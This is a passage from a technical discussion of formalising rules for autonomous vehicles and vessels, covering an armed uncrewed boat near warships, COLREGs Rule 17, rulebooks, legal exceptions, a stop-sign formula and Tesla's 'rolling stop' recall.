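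|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Broken | Broken | The decision to stay armed |
| Yes | No | Broken | Kept | Sensing or recognition |
| No | Yes | Kept | Broken | The decision to stay armed |
| No | No | Kept | Kept | Nothing |

A tester who checks only the rule about the world will miss the third case, in which the boat stayed armed although it believed a ship was there. No ship was in danger, but the boat would presumably do the same beside a real one. Checking only the rule about belief would pass a boat that can't detect ships, like the car with the broken microphone. It makes sense to check both rules and to judge safety by the rule about the world.

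Some researchers set this difficulty aside. Krasowski and Althoff assume that their ship observes the other vessel without measurement error, so the true condition and the believed one are the same. Eriksen and colleagues also gave their simulated boat exact positions. Because the part of their system that chooses the rule switches between discrete states, they expect it to need cleaner data than the short-range layer.

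In *Staying on Spec*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) allow for the error when testing a condition. Their software calculates a set of possible states for the other vessel a moment from now. It then scores each condition at the most and least favourable points of that set, and a positive score means that the condition holds. If both scores are positive, the condition holds throughout the set, and if both are negative, it fails throughout. If the signs differ, the software cannot determine whether the condition will hold. The set is statistical, so the true state can occasionally fall outside it.

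The same approach works for the boat. A reading of 2,100 m means the true distance is between 1,950 and 2,250 m, so the ship may or may not be within 2,000 m. For a prohibition like this one, the boat should treat the condition as true if any distance in that range would make it true. The switch-on distance already includes 150 m for this reason.

### When the boat cannot identify the ship

The boat may know the distance to a radar contact without knowing whether the contact is a naval vessel. The drafter has to choose a default, and can do so in the wording of the condition (∧ means "and"):

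- Disarm unless the contact is known to be something else: □((*near* ∧ ¬*known_other*) → ¬*armed*)
- Stay armed unless the contact is known to be naval: □((*near* ∧ *known_naval*) → ¬*armed*)

Under the first default, the boat disarms for every fishing boat it fails to recognise. In a busy strait it might rarely be ready for its task, and an enemy who learned of the default could disarm it with decoys. Under the second default, failing to recognise a warship even once leaves the boat armed beside it, which the commander wanted to prevent.

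If the boat meets 100 unidentified contacts, of which two are naval vessels, the first default causes 98 needless disarmings and the second causes two violations. The first is better if one violation is worse than 49 needless disarmings. This is probably true in most peacetime operations, but a commander who expects an attack might judge otherwise.

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) points towards the cautious default but doesn't directly cover this case. It advises treating an uncrewed system as "unsafe until a safe state can be verified", for example after the system has been out of contact. That advice concerns the state of the vehicle itself, so applying it to the identity of another ship is an extension. The guide also notes that having weapons armed is unsafe before deployment but safe for everyone except the enemy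 while engaging a target, so even a cautious default has to specify the phase of the mission.

The boat could instead ask a person. If an answer takes a minute, a vessel closing at 20 m/s covers 1,200 m in the meantime, so the boat has to ask at 3,450 m or turn away to gain time. The boat still needs a default in case nobody answers.

### Rule 17: hold course, then may act, then must act

In some encounters, neither acting nor waiting is the cautious choice. Ships follow the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs). *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a safety code adopted in 2026 requires autonomous ships to comply with them too. When two power-driven vessels cross, the one that has the other on its starboard (right) side must give way. The other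 is the "stand-on" vessel, and if it turns unexpectedly, it could undo the first vessel's manoeuvre.

Rule 17 sets out the stand-on vessel's duties in three stages. CustomsMobile's *Action by stand-on vessel (Rule 17)* reproduces the official US text for inland waters. The international text, in the North of England P&I Association's *Colregs Rule 17 Action by Stand On Vessel* (2016), differs only in spelling and punctuation. In the table, *apparent* means it has become apparent to the stand-on vessel that the other vessel is not taking appropriate action. *Too_close* means the other vessel can no longer avoid a collision by its own action alone.

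| Stage | Official wording | As a conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Must hold course | "shall keep her course and speed" | □((*stand_on* ∧ ¬*apparent* ∧ ¬*too_close*) → *hold*) |
| May act | "may, however, take action to avoid collision by her maneuver alone" | (*stand_on* ∧ *apparent* ∧ ¬*too_close*) → ¬O(*hold*) |
| Must act | "shall take such action as will best aid to avoid collision" | □((*stand_on* ∧ *too_close*) → *avoid*) |

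The first and last stages are conditional requirements. The middle stage is a permission, but a tester still has to know when it begins, because a vessel that turns just before then has broken the rule. That moment depends on what was apparent to the vessel, so the tester needs a record of its software's assessments as well as the tracks of both ships.

The last stage applies when the vessels are too close "from any cause", so the stand-on vessel can go straight from having to hold course to having to act if the other vessel suddenly turns towards it.

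A conditional prohibition applies in the middle stage. As IALA COLREG's *Rule 17* summarises it, if circumstances allow, a power-driven vessel that uses the permission in a crossing must not turn to port (left) for another power-driven vessel on its port side. The other vessel must still give way throughout.

Krasowski and Althoff have formulas for holding course and for an emergency, but none for the stage in between, when the stand-on vessel may turn. Their ship holds its course until it is no longer the stand-on vessel or an emergency begins. This is a reasonable design, since turning in the middle stage is optional. It would be an unfair test of other ships, because a ship that lawfully turned during that stage would fail.

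The formula also starts an emergency under a different condition from the law's. Under Rule 17, the duty to act begins when the other vessel can no longer prevent a collision by its own action alone. The formula's emergency begins when an action the other vessel might take within a set time could cause a collision. That can become true much earlier, so the formula may require a turn while the law still requires a steady course. The emergency ends only when the other vessel is behind, moving away and beyond a set distance, which leaves a clear gap between the conditions for starting and ending it.

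Eriksen and colleagues divide Rule 17 between two layers of software. The planning layer holds course, and the short-range layer turns the boat if the other vessel comes too close, without distinguishing when the boat may turn from when it must. In one simulation a crossing vessel did not give way as required, and the boat avoided it by 185.5 m. Eriksen and colleagues report that the boat turned to port, "as advised" by Rule 17, but they summarise the rule as saying that a stand-on vessel should avoid turning to port. One of these statements is presumably a mistake, and writing the prohibition as a formula would have exposed it.

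In the same system, the part that chooses the rule has to return to a "safe" state before it can enter the emergency state. *A COLREGs-Compliant Motion Planner for Autonomous Maneuvering of Marine Vessels in Complex Environments* (2020) allows a switch to the emergency state from any other state, which fits the phrase "from any cause" better. Both systems still need to rank duties when a third vessel is present, because a ship can be required to hold its course for one vessel and turn for another.

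### Replacing vague words with numbers

The drafter can replace "near" with a number if they know what harm the rule should prevent and can measure what that harm depends on. If the commander fears that a weapon will go off by accident and hit the ship, the distance can be based on the weapon's range. If the commander fears alarming an allied crew, the right distance depends on visibility, the boat's heading and how tense relations are that week, so a fixed 2,000 m would be too strict on some days and too lax on others.

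Even a well-chosen number creates a sharp cutoff. If the cutoff is 2,000 m, a boat may stay armed at 2,001 m, and software that tries to finish its task quickly may learn to operate right at the cutoff. A vague word gives the software no exact cutoff to learn.

Different engineers may also choose different numbers for the same words. Under the COLREGs, two ships meet head-on if their courses are opposite or "nearly" so. Eriksen and colleagues report that court decisions suggest a tolerance of 6 degrees either way, but use 22.5 degrees themselves to make their system more robust. Dietrich and colleagues use 10 degrees. Two ships whose courses are 8 degrees from opposite are therefore meeting head-on by both engineering figures, but crossing by the courts' figure. This affects their duties, because both ships must turn to starboard when they meet head-on, while in a crossing one must hold its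 course.

The word "safe" loses more of its meaning when it is formalised. Under the COLREGs, a safe speed is one at which the ship can still take effective action and stop in time, given the prevailing conditions. Krasowski and Althoff turn this into a fixed maximum speed. Their simulated ship cannot physically exceed it, so they do not check the rule. The fixed maximum is precise, but it replaces a norm with a physical limit that a ship at full speed in fog would satisfy.

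Some researchers treat a condition as a matter of degree instead of setting a sharp threshold. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that "safe distance" and "shall give way" have no standard quantitative definition, and describes work that uses fuzzy logic to give such terms a value between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. A passing distance might then count as 0.7 safe. This is closer to how sailors talk, but a tester who needs a verdict still has to choose a cut-off, and someone has to justify how the scale assigns its values.

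"As soon as practicable" is easier to replace with a deadline when the drafter knows how long the action takes. If disarming takes 5 seconds, a 5-second deadline is fair, although a boat that could disarm in 1 second may then take all 5, and a damaged boat that does its best in 6 breaks the rule. The drafter can keep the deadline as the limit for compliance and record the actual time as a measure of effectiveness. The Department of Defense's guide advises operators to load and energise weapons "as late as possible", without giving a figure or an example. A drafter could replace this phrase with "no more than 60 seconds before the planned release", if the weapon can reliably be made ready in that time.

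Some words in the rules have not yet been defined numerically. Krasowski and Althoff report that the COLREGs do not specify how to interpret minimising risk in an emergency, so they could not formally specify it or verify that their ship does it. Instead, they designed an emergency controller for three kinds of situation and used its manoeuvres as the required behaviour. A check against the resulting formula can confirm that the ship ran the controller, but a person still has to judge whether the manoeuvre was good.

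## Exceptions and conflicts between rules

Suppose a driverless car has two unconditional rules: "never cross a solid line" and "never stand still in a traffic lane". It can follow both on a clear road. But if a van breaks down in front of it and the lane is too narrow to pass without crossing the solid line in the middle of the road, the car must eventually break one of the rules or hit the van, even if it slows to a crawl first.

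In symbols, the rules are □¬*cross* and □¬*stand*, and a third rule, □¬*hit*, forbids collisions. Because of the van, ◇(*stand* ∨ *cross* ∨ *hit*) is also true of the road, where ∨ means "or". No trace satisfies all four statements.

### Finding a clash before deployment

A solver is a program that looks for a way to make a set of statements true together. Given the three rules and a clear road, it returns a trace in which the car drives on. Once an engineer adds the statement about the van, the solver reports that no such trace exists. Many solvers can also identify a small group of conflicting statements, which shows the drafter what to repair.

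A drafter may not have thought of a van blocking the lane, so it is more useful to have the solver search for any situation in which every action breaks a rule. In a small model, the car's lane is blocked or free and the oncoming lane is busy or empty, which makes four situations. In each, the car can drive on, wait or cross the line. The solver checks all twelve combinations of situation and action and returns the two situations with a blocked lane. It can find conflicts only in situations that the model includes, so it would find none if the model left out breakdowns.

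*A Framework for Defining Behavior Modes in Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Inclezan, Harders and Tummala, 2024) uses a narrower test from the policy language AOPL. Software translates the rules into a logic program, and a solver computes its "answer sets", which are consistent sets of conclusions. The policy counts as consistent if the program has at least one answer set in every state of the modelled world. This test detects a policy that both permits and forbids crossing the line, but it does not detect the conflict behind the van, because "do not cross" and "do not stand" concern different actions and only the van makes them incompatible.

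The test also misses cases where the policy both requires and forbids an action, because AOPL treats obligations and permissions as separate statements. Inclezan and colleagues count these cases separately. An engineer can find the conflict behind the van only by using the solver to search for a whole plan that gets past the van without a violation.

Some conflicts arise because the car doesn't plan far enough ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a planner that plans only a short way ahead and keeps to a rule until the car is near a traffic sign, when a violation may be unavoidable. A longer planning horizon would prevent this, so before adding an exception, a drafter should check whether the car could have avoided the conflict.

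### Writing the exception into the condition

The simplest remedy is to make the prohibition conditional. The formula □(¬*blocked* → ¬*cross*) forbids crossing unless the lane is blocked, but then it allows the car to pull out in front of a lorry. A better version is □(*cross* → (*blocked* ∧ *clear*)), where *clear* means the oncoming lane is free for the whole manoeuvre.

Legislators and courts write exceptions in the same way. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from the United States. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for state traffic laws, prohibits stopping in an intersection but allows it "when necessary to avoid conflict with other traffic". A Texas court held that a driver may prudently leave the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from the bike lane.

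Under the exception, a car that passes the van breaks no rule, so a tester records no violation. But *blocked* needs a careful definition. If it covers any stationary vehicle ahead, the exception also permits the car to use the wrong side of the road to overtake a queue at a red light.

This remedy becomes laborious when there are many rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, estimate that a car needs about 200 rules to cover driving in Massachusetts or Singapore completely. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs. If one pair in a hundred clashed, the drafter would have to write 199 exceptions, and some of those would need exceptions of their own.

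### Letting one rule defeat another

A defeasible rule holds by default and gives way when a stronger rule applies. In AOPL, drafters mark such rules with "normally" and state separately which rule wins:

- *d1*: normally, the car may not cross a solid line.
- *d2*: normally, the car may cross a solid line if its lane is blocked and the oncoming lane is clear.
- *prefer(d2, d1)*: *d2* overrides *d1*.

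The translation into a logic program adds a hidden condition to every "normally" rule, "unless this case is abnormal". The *prefer* line makes a case abnormal for *d1* whenever the condition of *d2* holds. On a clear road, only *d1* applies, so the car may not cross. Behind the van, *d1* no longer applies and *d2* permits the crossing. A drafter can later add *d3*, which forbids crossing near the crest of a hill, and let it override *d2* without rewriting either earlier rule. Rules without "normally" are strict and always override defeasible rules that contradict them.

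The solver can also help a drafter spot a missing priority. If the drafter forgets the *prefer* line, the solver finds two answer sets for the car behind the van, one in which it may cross and one in which it may not. If both rules are strict, the solver finds none. A drafter can therefore tell an unresolved choice from a contradiction by counting answer sets.

Long chains of overrides may be hard for people to follow. *Mind the Gaps* says that exceptions and rule hierarchies should be intuitive to human readers, but leaves part of this problem to future work. Explicit exceptions also help after an incident. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, describes a framework by Manas and Paschke that lets a monitor check whether an exception justified an apparent violation.

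### Ranking the rules

Both remedies depend on someone foreseeing the conflict. Censi and colleagues developed "rulebooks" at the driverless-car company nuTonomy to let a car choose even when every option breaks a rule.

In a rulebook, a rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it. An outcome, which Censi and colleagues call a realization, covers the movements of the car and everyone else in the scene. A score of zero means full compliance. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, a function that returns only 0 or 1 would score 46 km/h and 90 km/h the same. If the function instead measures the time spent above the limit, the car gets a lower score by slowing down sooner. Multiplying that time by the largest excess also penalizes higher speeds. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

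The rulebook then orders the rules by priority. One rule may rank above another, two may rank equally, or the rulebook may leave their order open. This ordering is a preorder, a partial order that also allows ties. Trajectory *x* is at least as good as trajectory *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less.

The car behind the van can either wait two minutes for the van to move or pass it by driving 30 m over the line (both numbers are illustrative).

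| Rule | Measure of violation | Wait | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not collide | Speed at impact, km/h | 0 | 0 |
| Do not cross the solid line | Metres driven over the line | 0 | 30 |
| Do not stand in the lane | Seconds standing still | 120 | 0 |

Both trajectories keep the collision rule, so the choice depends on how the other two rules rank below it.

| Order below the collision rule | Better trajectory | Reason |
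|---|---|---|
| Line above standing | Wait | 0 m over the line is better than 30 m |
| Standing above line | Pass | 0 seconds is better than 120 |
| No order between them | Neither | Each trajectory is better on one rule |
| Merged by adding metres and seconds | Pass | A total of 30 is better than 120 |

If an oncoming car would hit the passing car at 20 km/h, waiting is better under all four arrangements, because the collision rule outranks every other rule. Where the rulebook ranks neither trajectory above the other, the developer may choose between them.

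Strict ranking of rules can produce absurd results. If the rule against crossing a line ranks above the rule against standing still, a car will wait all day to avoid driving one metre over the line. Reversing the order would make the car cross the line to save one second.

Censi and colleagues also tested a case in which a collision was unavoidable. They gave the planner false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed 12.9 m to stop. With a single collision rule, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding collisions caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the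 wrong way there.

Developers can refine a rulebook in three ways without reversing any of its existing strict preferences. They can add a priority between two unordered rules, merge rules of equal rank, or add a new rule below all the others. A regulator could therefore fix the main priorities and leave the details to manufacturers. Censi and colleagues say that the priorities for safety and liability should be set by national regulations, written after public discussion, and not by engineers.

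### Thresholds, uncertainty and real-time planning

The original rulebook compares outcomes, but a planner has to choose before it knows what other people will do. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule a way of measuring risk and a threshold of acceptable risk. The rule then counts only the risk above that threshold. This also makes the ranking less rigid. If the solid-line rule had a threshold of 40 m, passing the van would be acceptable under that rule, and the two-minute wait would determine the choice.

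In the paper's main example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 m ahead. Some may step into the road by accident, and others because they think a slowing car is giving way. The collision score is the square of the speed at impact.

| Trajectory | Chance of a collision | Collision score if it happens | Other violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | None |
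| Brake gently | 1% | 175 | Slows traffic slightly |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | None | Slows traffic and jolts passengers |
| Move 1 m out of the lane | 0 | None | Leaves the lane |

Gentle braking raises the expected collision score from 0.225 to 1.75, because more pedestrians step out. If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, the best choice is to keep going. If not, the car should brake to a stop or move over, depending on whether the lane rule tolerates a deviation of 1 m. A designer who looks only at the worst case, and accepts a score of 175 but not 225, would choose gentle braking. The same ranking can therefore justify any of the four trajectories. A regulator who sets the priorities but not the thresholds leaves much of the decision to the manufacturer.

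*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) adds a search method that takes the rules in order of priority and discards the driving policies that cannot be best under the rules considered so far. If any policies meet a rule's threshold, the method keeps all of them as candidates. Otherwise, it looks for those that come closest. An engineer can stop the search early and still get a guaranteed bound on how far the result is from the best one. The guarantee requires a known limit on how quickly risk changes as the policy changes, which may be hard to establish for real traffic.

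Other planners give up strict priority between rules so that they can compute plans faster. The planner in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) sorts nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. It adds up the squared violations, with much larger weights for the higher tiers, and makes a new plan ten times a second. If the weights were 1,000 for safety and 1 for comfort, a safety violation of 0.1 would add 1,000 × 0.1² = 10 to the total, while a comfort violation of 4 would add 1 × 4² = 16. Given a choice between the two, the planner would accept the safety violation, which a strict ranking would never allow.

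Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge this and say their system favours rule priority but does not guarantee it. In 150 recorded driving scenarios, the system followed safety and regulatory rules about as well overall as a replay of the human drivers, but its compliance with speed limits was 2.3 percentage points lower. The system also records how far each plan departs from each rule, so an engineer can see the trade-offs.

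How violations are measured can matter as much as how the rules are ranked. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) formalises 19 driving rules and shows that a clearance rule can count either the largest shortfall or the sum of all shortfalls. A car that comes 0.5 m too close once does worse by the first measure than a car that comes 0.1 m too close ten times, but better by the second.

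Chang and colleagues also describe two real cases. A Waymo car swerved towards the oncoming lane to avoid a rider who had fallen from a scooter, and a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. They interpret the second case as putting comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. A rulebook that ranked staying on the correct side above comfort, as is usual, would have kept the Tesla in its lane.

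### Agents with several modes of compliance

A controller can decide how much compliance matters compared with finishing quickly, instead of ranking individual rules. Inclezan and colleagues define five modes for this.

| Mode | What the plan must avoid | What it then prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Paranoid | Anything not expressly permitted, and any breach of an obligation | The shortest plan |
| Cautious | Any known breach | The highest share of expressly permitted actions, then a short plan |
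| Pragmatic | Any known breach | The shortest plan, then a high share of expressly permitted actions |
| Lazy | Any breach of an obligation | The lowest share of forbidden actions, then a short plan |
| Non-conforming | Nothing | The shortest plan |

In tests on eleven small traffic problems with stop signs, speed limits and pedestrians, the paranoid mode never found a plan, because traffic rules rarely list what drivers may do. The non-conforming mode found a shorter plan than the cautious mode in nine of the eleven. In some of the cautious and pragmatic plans, the car drove at 5 mph on a 25 mph street, which complied with every rule but would have held up traffic.

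The cautious mode also led an agent to make an unnecessary detour to unlock a door in a test in which it moved between rooms. The agent took ten steps, compared with four in the pragmatic mode. Unlocking doors was expressly permitted, so the detour raised the share of permitted actions. Counting breaches avoids this incentive, because extra permitted actions don't change the count.

Inclezan and colleagues suggest that the non-conforming mode could suit a rescue in which compliance would take too much time. For a car, this mode is too permissive, since it drops the rule against hitting pedestrians along with the rule against crossing solid lines. If the rules are ranked instead, the car can break the less important rule and still follow the other. A controller with several modes also needs a conditional rule that specifies when the agent may switch between them.

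### Duties that arise from a breach

A car that has entered a junction on red should still drive out of it, because stopping in the middle would be worse. The rule "if you have entered the junction, clear it" therefore has to apply even to a car that entered illegally. Logicians call such a rule a contrary-to-duty obligation.

Simple deontic logic handles such duties badly. It reads O(*p*) as "*p* is true in every ideal world", where an ideal world is one in which nobody breaks a rule. Let *enter* mean that the car enters on red, and *clear* that it then drives out. The basic rule is O(¬*enter*), and there are two obvious ways to add the second duty:

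- O(*enter* → *clear*). In an ideal world the car never enters on red, so this "if" statement is true whatever follows the arrow. O(*enter* → *park in the middle*) is equally true, and the formula gives the car no guidance.
- *enter* → O(*clear*). Once the car has entered, O(*clear*) follows. But a car can clear only a junction it has entered, so O(*clear*) implies O(*enter*), which contradicts O(¬*enter*).

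The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a well-known puzzle of this kind in 1963. Stating the rules in terms of time removes much of the difficulty for a tester. The two duties become □(*red* → ¬*enter*) and □(*inside* → ◇≤8 ¬*inside*), and the tester checks each against the trace separately. A car that enters on red breaks only the first rule if it leaves after five seconds, but breaks both if it stops in the middle for a minute.

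Once a vehicle has entered a junction on red, a planner that accepts only fully compliant trajectories has none to choose from. A rulebook can still rank the available trajectories. They all include the same red-light violation and score equally on that rule, so the ranking depends on the other rules.

When both duties apply at once, as in "keep to the limit, but if you exceed it, do so by no more than 10 km/h", a measure of violation helps because driving 8 km/h over the limit scores better than driving 30 km/h over. Distinguishing the duties by when they apply does not help in such cases.

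D'Amato and colleagues allow the planner to break a traffic rule only if the car will be complying with the rules again, or have reached a safe state, by the end of the planned trajectory, which usually covers about ten seconds. This prevents the planner from choosing a manoeuvre that only delays a crash until just after the plan ends.

### Whether a car may ever break the speed limit

The formula for a speed limit is simple, but people disagree about whether it should have exceptions. Fisher and colleagues report in a footnote that German law forbids drivers to exceed a limit even in life-threatening situations, because nobody should endanger one person to save another. They cite no statute or court decision in the footnote.

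German legislation does not support such an absolute claim, because the Act on Regulatory Offences, which covers ordinary speeding, has a necessity clause in section 16. A person who breaks a rule to avert a present danger to life does not act unlawfully if there is no other way to avert it, the interest they protect substantially outweighs the one they harm, and the means are appropriate. Section 34 of the Criminal Code has a similar clause for crimes. The argument about endangering others belongs to this weighing of interests, and it is much stronger on a busy street than on an empty road at night. A driver who could have called an ambulance would also struggle to show that speeding was necessary.

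American law has a similar defence. D'Amato and colleagues summarise Florida's version, which requires a real and imminent danger that the defendant did not intentionally cause, no reasonable alternative, and a harm avoided that outweighs the harm done. In a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody need "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". Drivers who use the defence admit the breach, and a judge or jury decides afterwards whether it was justified. Because software has to decide beforehand, its designers need to give it a rule for when a breach is justified.

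The proposed rule rests on the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm other road users. The car may break a traffic rule only to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, when it has no lawful way to avoid that collision and predicts that obeying the rule would cause more harm than breaking it. It must not breach its duty to anyone else in the process. For example, it may exceed the speed limit to escape an oncoming vehicle if braking would not work.

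D'Amato and colleagues illustrate the last condition with a pedestrian who steps in front of the car on a road with a double yellow line. If the other lane is empty, the car may cross the line. If another vehicle is coming, the car must stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can, even if it will hit the pedestrian. A rulebook that minimises the energy transferred to people might instead send the car across the line if the predicted crash there is milder. They object that nobody can reliably predict crash outcomes several seconds ahead, and that a car should not use one person to save another.

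The approach of D'Amato and colleagues depends heavily on the minimum distance the car must keep from other road users. They acknowledge that if designers set this distance too large, the car will not swerve even when the oncoming driver has plenty of room. Their exception also applies only to collisions, so it would not cover the drive to hospital in the California case.

In all other situations, D'Amato and colleagues favour strict compliance with explicit rules. If automated cars obey the traffic code, lawmakers can change how they behave by changing the code, and other road users can predict what they will do. Developers who think a rule is pointless should raise it with the regulator. Otherwise, programmers would be choosing which laws to follow for every car that runs their software, not just for one car as a speeding driver does.

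Ordinary traffic is the hardest case for this view. Wongpiromsarn gives the example of a road with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80 mph, and suggests that either speed may raise the risk of a crash. D'Amato and colleagues find no legal defence for speeding to keep up with others, and accept that strict compliance may slow automated cars down. Engineers may be tempted to settle the matter themselves. For instance, a rule in the traffic test by Inclezan and colleagues lets the car exceed speed limits below 55 mph by 5 mph.

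The argument for strict rules is stronger when traffic on a particular road regularly exceeds the speed limit than in an emergency. Speeding there is a lasting and visible problem, so the authorities have time to raise the limit, enforce it or write an exception. They don't have that time when a car is about to be hit from the side, but legislators can approve a general exception for imminent collisions in advance, and testers can then check each use of it against the recorded trace.

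## Traffic rules written as behaviour criteria

Rule 171 of the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to using the roads, states: "You MUST stop behind the line at a junction with a 'Stop' sign". It adds: "Wait for a safe gap in the traffic before you move off." *Mind the Gaps* uses the rule as an example of one that a driverless car's software should be able to apply. A learner driver understands it immediately, but a drafter has to make several choices before a program can check it.

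### From the stop-sign law to a formula

The Code is guidance, so the drafter also needs the legislation behind it. Section 36 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to disobey the sign, and *Mind the Gaps* gives the penalty as £100 and three points on the driver's licence. The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions define what the sign requires. They also require the driver to stop before entering the major road if the line is not clearly visible, a case that rule 171 omits.

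Countries differ on where a driver must stop. Section 22450 of the California Vehicle Code requires a driver to stop at the line if there is one, otherwise before the near crosswalk, and if there is neither, at the entrance to the other road. A car that drives in two countries with different rules needs a separate definition of where to stop for each.

For the British rule, the drafter might define the words as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

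| Words in the law | Definition | Why the drafter needs it |
|---|---|---|
| "the line" | The edge of the white line nearest the approaching car, or the edge of the major road if the line is not visible | Snow or worn paint may hide the line |
| "stop" (*stopped*) | The car's speed has been 0.1 m/s or less for 0.5 seconds, with its front bumper no more than 2 m behind the line | Speed sensors are noisy, and a car may also stop further back in a queue |
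| "before entering" (*cross*) | *cross* is true at the first reading with the front bumper past the line | A car may stop with its front wheels already over the line |

The law sets no minimum time for a stop and no maximum distance from the line, but a behaviour criterion needs both. Without a minimum time, one faulty speed reading of zero would count as a stop. The 2 m limit means that a car that stops second in a queue must stop again at the line instead of following the car in front over it. This limit is stricter than the law, because a driver who stops 3 m back at an empty junction has still stopped behind the line.

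With these definitions, a program can check the stop-sign formula from earlier, □(*cross* → ◆≤10 *stopped*), which requires the car to have stopped within the ten seconds before it crosses.

The sentence about a safe gap needs its own formula, □(¬*gap* → ¬*cross*), which is a conditional prohibition. "Safe" is vague, but the Regulations contain a more useful test, which forbids a driver to cross the line if this is likely to endanger anyone or to make a driver on the major road change speed or course to avoid an accident. A tester can check the other vehicle's trace for hard braking or a swerve. A car can stop correctly and then pull out in front of a lorry, so the tester should report the results for stopping and for crossing separately.

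### Checking a rolling stop

Suppose a car slows to 2.5 m/s approaching the sign and then passes it without stopping. It drove faster than that for the ten seconds before the table begins.

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance from bumper to line (m) | *stopped* | *cross* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 20.5 | No | No |
| 1 | 6.5 | 13.0 | No | No |
| 2 | 4.5 | 7.5 | No | No |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4.0 | No | No |
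| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | No | No |
| 4.7 | 2.5 | −0.25 | No | Yes |

Until 4.7 seconds, *cross* is false, so the car has not broken the rule and could still stop. At 4.7 seconds, *cross* becomes true. The program checks the previous ten seconds, finds that *stopped* was never true, and reports a violation. Stopping 2 m further on does not change the result.

The car's lowest speed near the line is worth recording along with the verdict, because it can help explain a failure. A car that creeps over the line at 0.2 m/s breaks the rule, but its engineers would probably look for a fault in the brake control. A car that crosses at 2.5 m/s seems to have treated the stop sign as a give-way sign or failed to detect it. Testers therefore check separately whether the car detects the sign and whether it stops in the right place.

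If a car's recorded position can be wrong by 0.5 m, a car that stopped 0.3 m behind the stop line may appear to have stopped beyond it. In a close case, a video of the line is better evidence than the car's estimate of its position.

### Tesla's rolling stop

The car in the table crosses the line at 2.5 m/s, or 5.6 mph. Tesla used the same speed as the ceiling for a feature called "rolling stop" in FSD Beta, its driver-assistance software. The feature let a car go through an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign, without stopping. Tesla described it in a defect report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car would roll through only if all seven of these conditions held:

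1. The feature was switched on in the FSD Beta settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. The software detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
6. The car had sufficient visibility as it approached.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

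If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. If *roll* means that all seven conditions held, Tesla had in effect replaced □(*cross* → ◆≤10 *stopped*) with □((*cross* ∧ ¬*roll*) → ◆≤10 *stopped*), which changed stopping from a required behaviour to a conditionally required one.

The feature can be defended on the grounds that many human drivers roll through empty junctions, and stopping there takes time without obviously protecting anyone. Its weakness is that conditions 4 and 5 depend on what the software detected, not on who was there. If the software missed a cyclist, condition 5 was met and the car could roll through. A full stop would have given the software more time to notice the cyclist. An unconditional rule to stop protects people even when detection fails, and the feature removed much of that protection. The report also doesn't define "relevant" or "sufficient", so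 an outsider could not have checked whether the feature met its conditions.

Tesla released the "rolling stop" feature in October 2020. The company met with NHTSA to discuss it on 10 and 19 January 2022, and decided on a recall the next day. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla estimated that all of them had the defect, since the software was working as designed. Tesla planned to disable the feature through an over-the-air update starting in early February. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, it told owners that later releases would also leave the feature out.

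Tesla reported that it knew of no crashes or injuries related to the feature. This is relevant to how dangerous the feature was, but not to whether the cars obeyed the stop-sign rule, which they broke every time the feature worked.

Tesla's 2023 recall of 362,758 vehicles also involved stop signs. NHTSA's summary, in Justia's *TESLA MODEL X 2022*, lists cars entering junctions with stop signs "without coming to a complete stop" among several faults. Tesla's description, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*, refers to manoeuvres that could infringe "local traffic laws or customs". Law and custom may conflict at a quiet all-way stop, where the law requires a full stop but the local custom may be to roll through.

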